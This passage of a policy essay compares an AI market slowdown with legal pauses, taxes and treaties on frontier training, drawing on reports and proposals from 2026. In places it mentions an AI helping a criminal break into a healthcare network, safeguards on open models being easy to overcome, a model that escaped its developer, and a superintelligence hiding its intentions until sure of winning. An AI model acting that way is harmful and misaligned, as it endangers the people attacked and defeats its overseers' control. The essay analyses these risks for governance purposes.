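By November 2026 attackers were combining cheap models with software that directs the models through an attack. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers pair this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers provide unauthorised access to closed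 models, so open release accounts for only part of the rise. Johnson also reports that a criminal simply asked the AI to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and it did so within 90 minutes. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that many attackers found older open models good enough, since their safeguards were easy to overcome.

The NCSC also gave reasons not to panic. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, that their software was easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Price cuts on closed models would give attackers some of the same help. *AI-powered cybercrime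 is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) lists high costs and restricted access as separate barriers to criminals, and a price war would lower only the first.

### Whether to wait for a first disaster

Many people who worry about extinction from AI have nonetheless declined to campaign against open models. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, expects open release to prove unsustainable eventually, but he would rather let that become obvious than put political effort into a ban now (*Open Questions On Open Weights*, August 2026).

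His main reason is that governments resist preparing for disasters and then overreact to them. He therefore thinks people should fight for early action only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He thinks takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Hacking is not, because a few billion dollars of damage would be enough to make governments act. He also sees a lot of good in open models because users can own them outright instead of depending on a few companies.

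Biological weapons worry him more. But most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects the first deaths from an AI-assisted attack to make governments panic.

Alexander concedes that the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. Suppose that attempts occur at random, once every two years on average. If effectiveness doubles every three months, there is a 32% chance that no attempt comes in time to serve as a warning. If it doubles every month, the chance is 69%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common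 as well, and if they came every six months on average, the 69% would fall to 22%. He adds that hacking alone would probably get people's attention. But a wave of hacking might lead governments to restrict only models that are good at hacking, and not those that are good at biology.

A ban would also leave every model released before it in circulation, so the harm done by waiting depends on how dangerous those models already are. Alexander is explaining why he won't campaign against open releases, but a donor who paid for stronger open models to slow OpenAI would bring forward the danger that Alexander is prepared to wait for.

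### More developers near the frontier

Publishing weights and methods could slow the leading developer but also let more groups do advanced work. Alexander thinks this spread is less of a problem than it once seemed. When OpenAI planned in its early days to publish its research, he objected because he thought anyone with the algorithms could become a frontier developer. He says training now takes so much computing power that most people can use an open model but cannot improve on it.

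That may become less true as models get better at AI research. Moonshot says that K3 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips, which matched or beat the standard tools on the tests it supported. K3 also designed a small chip in one 48-hour run. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, points out that Moonshot did not say it had used any of this work to train K3, and suspects that the company tuned the model to do well on benchmarks. But he also notes that most AI policy assumes there are few enough companies for a government to deal with, and that this assumption fails when models are released openly.

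If each capable developer has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 6% with three developers and 26% with fifteen. Each of the fifteen would have to cut its own risk to 0.4% to bring the total back to 6%. A slower frontier would help if it meant that all fifteen had weaker models, but not if the danger came from abilities that models already had.

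A price war without open release has a more mixed effect. It discourages newcomers, who can expect to earn very little, but it also makes copying models cheaper. If token prices fell tenfold, the output that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would cost $100,000 instead of $1 million. A crash could spread expertise as researchers left failing companies for new employers, some of which would also have cheap chips.

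### Safety work on a smaller budget

A safety team brings in little revenue, so a developer short of money might cut it early. In *After the AI Crash*, a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator research group, Ramzanali (2026) expects the largest technology companies to respond to a bust by pausing spending that doesn't make money, including research. The forecast is about research in general, and safety research may not be cut more than the rest.

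Frontier developers' behaviour so far is weak evidence of how they would act with less money, because investors have given them plenty. OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, yet it moved resources to safety after a model escaped. So a developer can lose money and still spend more on safety, at least while investors keep funding it and it is alarmed by a recent accident. Safety work can also protect sales, because a bank or hospital may refuse to use a model that has escaped from its developer.

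The contrary case is that slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which is partly why Lambert welcomes it. Whether the extra time makes up for a smaller budget depends on which falls further. In the earlier example, a developer that lost half its computing took 20 months to reach a goal that had been 12 months away, or 39 months if its algorithms also improved half as fast. The table shows how much safety work it could do before reaching the goal, in months of work at the old budget:

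| Cut to the safety budget | Goal reached in 20 months | Goal reached in 39 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 39 |
| Half | 10 | 19.5 |
| Four-fifths | 4 | 7.8 |

Without the slowdown, the developer would have done 12 months of safety work. The slowdown leaves it better off only if it cuts the safety budget by less than 40% in the first case, or less than 69% in the second. Some preparation, such as replacing old software or writing laws, needs time more than money, and a slowdown helps with that whatever happens to safety budgets. Independent safety groups could also lose funding if their donors' wealth is in AI shares.

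Low prices can put pressure on safety testing even if nobody cuts its budget. If a developer expects to earn money from a model for a year before a rival replaces it, a four-week safety test takes up 8% of that time. If it expects only four months, the test takes up 23%. This pressure comes mainly from rivals training their own models, because a developer that relies on copying can't start until the model is on sale.

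Thin margins also leave developers less money to monitor for misuse. If a developer charges $1 per million tokens and running the model costs 50 cents, it can easily afford 2 cents for monitoring. If competition pushes the price down to 52 cents, monitoring takes the entire margin. Closed developers in a price war can therefore still stop criminals from using their models, but they have less incentive to pay for the monitoring this requires.

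### Credit, savings and jobs

A gradual fall in prices mostly moves money from developers to their customers, who can spend it on something else. The sudden loss of confidence that Dukakis hoped for would be much more harmful, because AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily. Ramzanali distinguishes a bust that stays mostly within the technology industry from a crash that spreads through credit markets, as in 2008.

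Even a bust in one industry can do a great deal of harm. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq index fell by 80% and took 15 years to return to its peak, and 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a similar fall now could cost American households more than $20 trillion, since they own far more shares than they did in 2000. If they cut their annual spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, businesses would lose $600 billion of sales a year.

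Losses could also spread through credit markets. Much of the money for data centres comes from private credit funds, which lend on behalf of pension schemes, life insurers and retirement savers. Meta helped to set up a separate company for its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. That company borrows against Meta's promise to buy computing from it, so the project does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Technology companies have at least $120 billion of debt in such arrangements. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had $14 billion of debt and only $5 billion of revenue in 2025. Nearly a third of that debt, almost a full year's revenue, was due in 2026.

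The companies also have close financial ties. Google has guaranteed the financing of an $8 billion data centre that two other companies are building for Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so if Anthropic failed, Google would lose money as a guarantor, an investor and a supplier.

Some of the reasons Ramzanali gave in March 2026 for expecting a crash are now out of date. Anthropic was then forecasting its first profit for no earlier than 2029, but it has since made an operating profit in one quarter. However, the big cloud companies have spent more than the $700 billion he expected for the year, so more money is at risk in a crash.

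He describes three ways that workers could lose their jobs. Companies that had found AI useful would keep using it to replace staff, even if AI investors had lost their money. A recession would force companies to make further cuts. And some companies already lay people off in anticipation of what AI will do, or blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Only the recession cuts depend on a crash. Low prices alone could speed up the replacement of workers, whether the models are open or closed. A crash would make it harder for those workers to find new jobs, and many Americans would lose their health insurance along with their wages.

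### Whether a crash would help or hurt AI rules

A crash could discredit people who have warned about powerful AI. If they had said dangerous systems were only a few years away and the companies building them then went bankrupt, many voters would decide the danger had been hype too. Politicians trying to revive the economy might also hesitate to restrict an industry that had just laid people off.

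Voters who reasoned this way would be confusing what a model earns with what it can do. K3 can attack a weakly defended network whether or not Moonshot makes a profit. A crash would, however, be evidence against forecasts of rapid progress if investors fled because new models had stopped improving. If they fled because excellent models had become almost free, people would keep seeing cyberattacks and layoffs, and the warnings would look better founded than before.

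If Alexander is right that governments overreact to disasters, a crash would probably lead to new rules, as the 2008 crisis did. Within two years of that crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation. Ramzanali thinks Congress wrote the law too hastily, and notes that the largest American banks are now bigger than before the crisis. He wants Congress to prepare for an AI crash before it happens.

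The rules that follow a crash may have little to do with dangerous models, though. Dodd-Frank dealt with finance because finance had caused the losses. Ramzanali's proposals include banning the circular deals in which suppliers invest in their customers, making companies disclose how they finance data centres, and expanding unemployment insurance. He also proposes an agency to regulate AI and digital markets, and Congress could later give it power to address the risks of frontier models. But he would have the government buy data centres from bankrupt companies and keep funding AI research for public purposes, which would put some of the computing capacity idled by a crash back into use.

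## How a market slowdown compares with a pause imposed by law

A government could slow frontier training directly by law, without waiting for it to become unprofitable. A statutory pause is a temporary legal ban or cap on training or improving frontier models. Since late 2025, supporters of such limits have published detailed designs, which differ mainly in what they restrict. One would control how American companies allocate their computing power, another would restrict the size of training runs worldwide, and another would restrict the total computing power used for research.

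### Limits on how developers use their computing

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, about a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. The group offers the US government four options.

The simplest pause imposed by law is a complete one. Developers could use their computing only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. They could keep earning money from existing models but would have no computing to train new ones. The group thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation, but regards it as a stopgap. Developers could prepare for it by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still make inference cheaper.

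A looser rule would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving models. Regulators would struggle to separate safety research from other research because much of it is both. The rule would therefore require developers to publish the results of their safety computing and most of the code. A developer that used this computing to build better models would pay the whole cost but share the gains with its rivals. The safety requirement might start at 5%, to limit the harm if developers misused all of it.

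These limits would be drastic for Anthropic. By the rough split given earlier, it uses 27% of its computing for customers and 73% for research and training. Under the limits, it would have to give customers 2.6 times as much computing, and could use only a fifteenth of its present research computing to improve models privately.

Instead of dividing up computing, the government could forbid developers from using any model in AI research until nine months after its training ended. This would make little difference if models contribute little to research, but a big difference if they are about to take it over. Outsiders could also usually use a new model before its developer could use it for research.

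The group would prefer a limit on risk if the government could carry it out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might cap that chance at about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group calls its limit enormously high, but its example assumes an unrestricted race carries a 75% risk. A risk limit would reward developers for choosing safer methods, even slow or expensive ones. However, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

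### A treaty that limits training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

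| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, countries would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for a banned run.

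The treaty would also stop research into better methods for training general AI, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues want this because better algorithms have been reducing the computing needed for a given ability about threefold a year. If that continued, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs after about four years. The researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

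An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would control the treaty, and each member would have a veto. The head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The restrictions might last for decades. Conditions for lifting them could include strong controls on misuse and several years of success in alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

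No plausible fall in the value of models could have the same effect as this treaty, because the treaty would ban many cheap training runs, and poor returns mainly discourage expensive ones. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.8 million at $3 per chip-hour, so thousands of companies could afford one even after model prices collapsed.

### A cap and a tax on research computing

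Felipe Calero's plan, published in June 2026 as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, falls between these two in severity. He cites an estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research computing. A limit on the runs alone would leave developers free to use the rest to improve their algorithms, so he would combine three measures:

1. A cap on the total computing that each company can use for research in a year.
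2. A tax on research computing below the cap, at a rate that rises with use and exempts small companies.
3. A limit on each training run, so that a company cannot put its whole allowance into one model.

Suppose a chip-hour costs $3. The government leaves the first 100 million hours untaxed, taxes the next 100 million at $3 each and the 100 million after that at $9 each, and allows no more. A developer that gains $5 from each extra hour stops at 100 million, because the next one would cost it $6. One that gains $8 stops at 200 million, because the next one would cost it $12. One that gains $15 would keep buying hours at $12 each, but the cap stops it at 300 million.

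Calero wants the government to be able to change the tax rates and the cap as evidence comes in, and perhaps to have some restrictions start automatically when warning signs appear. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to do safety research.

### What the law provides in December 2026

No US federal statute limits frontier training. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one as enacted by August. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, addresses intimate images published without consent. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

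The Trump administration has relied mostly on cooperation. In June, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). On 29 September, the White House added another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised this approach as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could one day check compliance with a cap on computing, but no such cap exists yet.

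The US government can act quickly when it has the legal power. In June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from accessing the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by blocking access for everyone (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones.

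Members of Congress have proposed going further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with sponsors from both parties. CAISI, the federal centre that tests models, could make companies keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development.
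- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

SAFE comes closest to a statutory pause, because CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). None of these proposals has become law.

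The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI did not report one recent incident, perhaps because the scope of the duty is unclear. The duty to report does not itself restrict training, though the reports might help officials decide when to restrict it.

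### The designs side by side

| | Market slowdown | AI Futures Project | Scher and colleagues | Calero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Poor expected returns | A US government decision, at the latest when AI can fully automate coding | A treaty between the US and China | Evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment or runaway AI research |
| What it limits | Runs that would lose money | Research computing, the models used in research, or risk | Training runs, chip clusters and research | Research computing and single runs |
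| Whom it binds | Developers that need a return | American frontier developers | Every country that joins | Large developers |
| Internal models | Only if they bring too little other benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other countries | Developers that live by selling models | No, unless governments agree | Yes, with pressure on those outside | No, unless governments agree |
| Who checks | Nobody needs to | Auditors inside companies | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Officials, using company records |
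| Who can adjust it | Nobody | US government | The council | The government |
| When it ends | When returns recover | When the government lifts it | When the dangers are under control | When society has had time to prepare |
| How fast it acts | Months to years after revenue falls | Almost at once for a full pause | Within months, once countries agree | Immediately on large runs, more slowly on algorithms |
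| Who bears the cost | Investors, lenders and workers | Developers | The AI industry, chip owners and people who would benefit from better models | Developers, though the state collects the tax |

A market slowdown does not require legislation, inspections or a treaty. Unlike an American law, it also reaches Chinese companies that depend on selling models. It gives officials no new power to abuse, whereas Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments by centralising chips and monitoring researchers.

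However, poor returns stop the least profitable training first, which is not necessarily the most dangerous. A developer might cancel a better customer-service model and keep training one that speeds up its own research. The nine-month rule would allow the customer-service model but restrict the use of new models in research.

Legal limits also act more predictably than a market slowdown. Anthropic could probably keep training for about three years after losing half its revenue, though it might choose to stop much sooner. A full pause would end its training as soon as the law took effect, even if training was still very profitable. But the law might take a long time to put in place. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START I arms treaty intermittently over nine years, and MIRI's draft would require inspections at least as intrusive as that treaty's.

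### Evasion, rivals abroad and the end of a pause

A developer could get around a cap on research by recording research as customer use, or by splitting itself into several companies. It could also pay an outside company to generate training data, which the AI Futures Project would forbid. Under that group's 5% allowance, a developer that hid another 10% of its computing would have three times as much as the law allowed for improving models. A strict limit therefore makes even a little cheating worthwhile. Calero suggests comparing a company's total computing with what it uses for inference, although a dishonest company could falsify the inference figure. A large training run is harder to disguise than many small experiments, so he also wants a separate limit on each run.

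Foreign rivals limit how long one country can pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that the gap is now four to eight months, but thinks catching up would take about a year because Chinese developers rely on copying American models and using American algorithms. The United States could resume training if China was about to take the lead. In the meantime, developers could improve their security. If that stopped Chinese companies from stealing the next models, the pause might leave America with a larger lead.

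Calero's company-by-company caps could also help weaker American developers catch up, because only the leaders would reach the caps. But he worries more about what happens when a short pause ends. Suppose the government bans large runs for six months but lets research continue, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. When the ban ends, a run on the same chips would be about 1.7 times as effective as before, and newer chips may add to the gain. Developers could quickly make up much of the delay. If that happened just as dangerous abilities were appearing, people would have less time to study them than without the pause.

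Calero therefore prefers a limit that rises slowly while researchers study those abilities. But during a long slowdown, the further unused technology advances beyond what the law allows, the more a developer or country can gain by breaking the law. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research would reduce this temptation, but they would hinder science much more.

A market slowdown can also end in a burst of training, especially if a crash leaves cheap chips behind. But it may end more gently than a legal pause, because companies that expect poor returns order fewer chips, which leaves developers with less new hardware when training resumes. Under a complete legal pause, developers could still profit from serving customers and might keep buying chips, which they could switch to training as soon as the law expired.

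### Taxes on profits and training data

Taxes make training less worthwhile, as a fall in market value does, but like a legal pause, they need a government to set the rate and collect the money. A tax on profits reduces what the developer keeps from V, while a tax on training data increases F.

A profit tax may have little effect if developers can deduct the cost of training. In the example at the start, a model costs $100 million to train and earns a margin of $140 million. If the government takes 30% of the $40 million profit, the developer pays $12 million and is still $28 million ahead, so it starts the run. If the government takes 30% of the whole margin, the developer keeps $98 million, which is less than the cost of training, so it does not start.

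A tax on very large profits would work better than cheap rival models against investors who hope that one developer will win outright. Cheap rivals might not deter these investors, since they expect the winner to have no close rivals. Suppose that a training run costs $250 million and is equally likely to earn $100 million or $500 million. It earns $300 million on average, so it is worth starting. If the government takes 80% of any earnings above $300 million, the better outcome falls to $340 million and the average to $220 million, which is less than the run costs. But a profit tax would miss models that developers use only for their own research, and companies with foreign subsidiaries could try to move their profits abroad.

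In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale proposed taxing training data instead. In its simplest form, their tax is:

tax = k × parameters × bytes of new training data

Here k is a rate that the government sets for each type of data. For example, the rate could be set to charge $1 billion for ChatGPT, about 200 times the cost of its training run, based on 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. At that rate, a medical model with 10 million parameters and 10 gigabytes of data would owe about $13. Because the tax counts only new data, a developer could not avoid it by training in many small stages.

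A tax formula that rose much more steeply with model size could spare small models and make large ones prohibitively expensive, but it would be fragile. If a model with half as many parameters turned out to be just as dangerous, the simple formula would halve the tax, while a very steep one might cut it a millionfold. Kaplan's account of progress in algorithms suggests that this is a serious risk, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer resources.

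One commenter thought a permit would work better than a tax. Carbon taxes suit millions of emitters who each do a similar amount of harm per tonne, the commenter argued, but frontier AI has a handful of developers, and the first to reach a new level does the most harm. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could move its computing to a more permissive country or split a large model into parts.

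In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz prefers a tax on large training runs that rises faster than their size, because he thinks a tax on using models would be very hard to enforce. A tax on chips and data centres would be easier to collect but would also fall on inference. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht objects that this amounts to a tax on capital.

Making computing more expensive also does not by itself lead a developer to spend more of its budget on safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, models competing developers and concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. The same doubt applies to a market slowdown, whereas Calero's higher cap for developers with good safety evidence would reward safety work directly.

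### When a limit works better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares taxes with direct limits. If a government knows every cost and benefit exactly, it can get the same result from either. For example, it can order companies to cut pollution by a certain amount, or set a tax on pollution that leads them to cut it by that amount. If the government doesn't know how much the cut will cost, a fixed tax leaves the size of the cut uncertain, while a fixed limit leaves the cost uncertain.

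Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

In the case of AI, the government wants more restraint, such as a cut in research computing. C″ is the rate at which the cost of another unit of restraint rises. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of another unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit does less good than the one before. σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of the cost of another unit. A price works better than a quantity if Δ is positive, and worse if Δ is negative.

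Suppose the government wants developers to cut their research computing by 50 units and expects the last unit to cost them $10 million. The true figure is equally likely to be $4 million higher or lower, so σ² is 16. Each additional unit costs $1 million more than the one before, so C″ is 1. A tax of $10 million a unit would lead developers to cut 46 units if the cost turned out high and 54 if low. A direct order would produce a cut of 50 in either case.

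The tax has an advantage because developers cut less when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap. This saves $8 million on average. But the cut is also sometimes too small to prevent serious harm:

| Fall in benefit with each further unit | Average benefit lost by using a tax | Average cost saved | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $4 million | $8 million | +$4 million |
| $1 million | $8 million | $8 million | 0 |
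| $5 million | $40 million | $8 million | −$32 million |

In the last row, restraint is very valuable up to about 50 units and much less valuable beyond that, as it would be if there were a dangerous threshold. If a developer needs a certain amount of computing to build a model that can escape human control, a cut just large enough to prevent that is worth far more than one that falls slightly short. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes. Ordering airlines to supply them may be inefficient, but offering a price and getting too few would be disastrous.

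For harms that grow gradually with computing, such as some job losses, the result supports a tax. Calero uses the same reasoning to recommend caps for catastrophic risks and taxes for social ones. But a cap won't help much unless the government knows roughly where the danger begins. Capability thresholds are uncertain, and a cap set just above one would also fail.

Two other features of AI strengthen the case for quantity limits. Weitzman found that prices work better when there are many producers with independent costs, because a single price shifts work to those with the lowest costs. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and a breakthrough at one may soon affect the others' costs. He also found that quantity limits do better when restraint tends to be most expensive at the times it is most valuable. A new training method could make a run both unusually dangerous and unusually profitable,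 so that a fixed tax would restrain developers least when the danger was greatest.

A market slowdown has this weakness too, and it lacks the main strength of a tax. Weitzman assumes that a government sets the price to reflect the expected harm. In a market slowdown, nobody sets the price, and the return on a training run depends on rivals, customers and chip costs. That return might be low while training is fairly safe and high once it becomes dangerous. Developers can often charge a premium for new abilities until rivals catch up, so the runs with the highest return may be the ones that a regulator would most want to examine.

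A government can combine price and quantity controls. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a well-designed combination, such as a price with upper and lower limits on quantity, does better than either alone. Calero's tax below a hard cap is one example, and tradable permits are another. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends learning from Europe's carbon permits. The European Union issued too many after 2005 and their price collapsed, but regulators were then able to tighten the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Calero is less keen on permits for AI because an operation used in frontier research may do far more harm than one used by a small start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from.

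### Combining low returns with a legal limit

Low returns could weaken developers' opposition to a legal pause by making it less costly for them. If a model costs $100 million to train and earns $140 million, banning the run costs its developer $40 million in profit. If competition reduces the revenue to $105 million, the ban costs only $5 million, and the developer has much less reason to pay lobbyists to fight it.

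A fall in returns might not change the politics of a pause much. Several developers already say they want a way to slow down together, but the administration has resisted their request for an antitrust exemption. Chip makers and data centre owners could then oppose a pause more strongly, because they would already be short of customers.

A legal pause could also affect the market value of models. With no successors, existing models would keep their customers for longer, which would raise developers' profits and give them more money for later training. But if the law made Anthropic offer customers 2.6 times as much computing, and its rivals had to do something similar, token prices would probably fall. The net effect would depend on how much demand for AI grew as prices fell.

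The combination is simpler with a tax. In the example based on Calero's plan, a developer that gains $8 from an extra chip-hour uses 200 million hours for research. If falling prices reduce that gain to $5, the developer uses only 100 million, and the government doesn't have to raise the tax. If the gain later rises to $15, the cap still limits the developer to 300 million hours, whereas a market slowdown alone would have ended.

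Lawmakers could also pass a cap on training during a slump, when it would restrict few runs and cost developers little, and leave it in place when the market recovers. But the need for a law would look least urgent then, because training would already be slowing.
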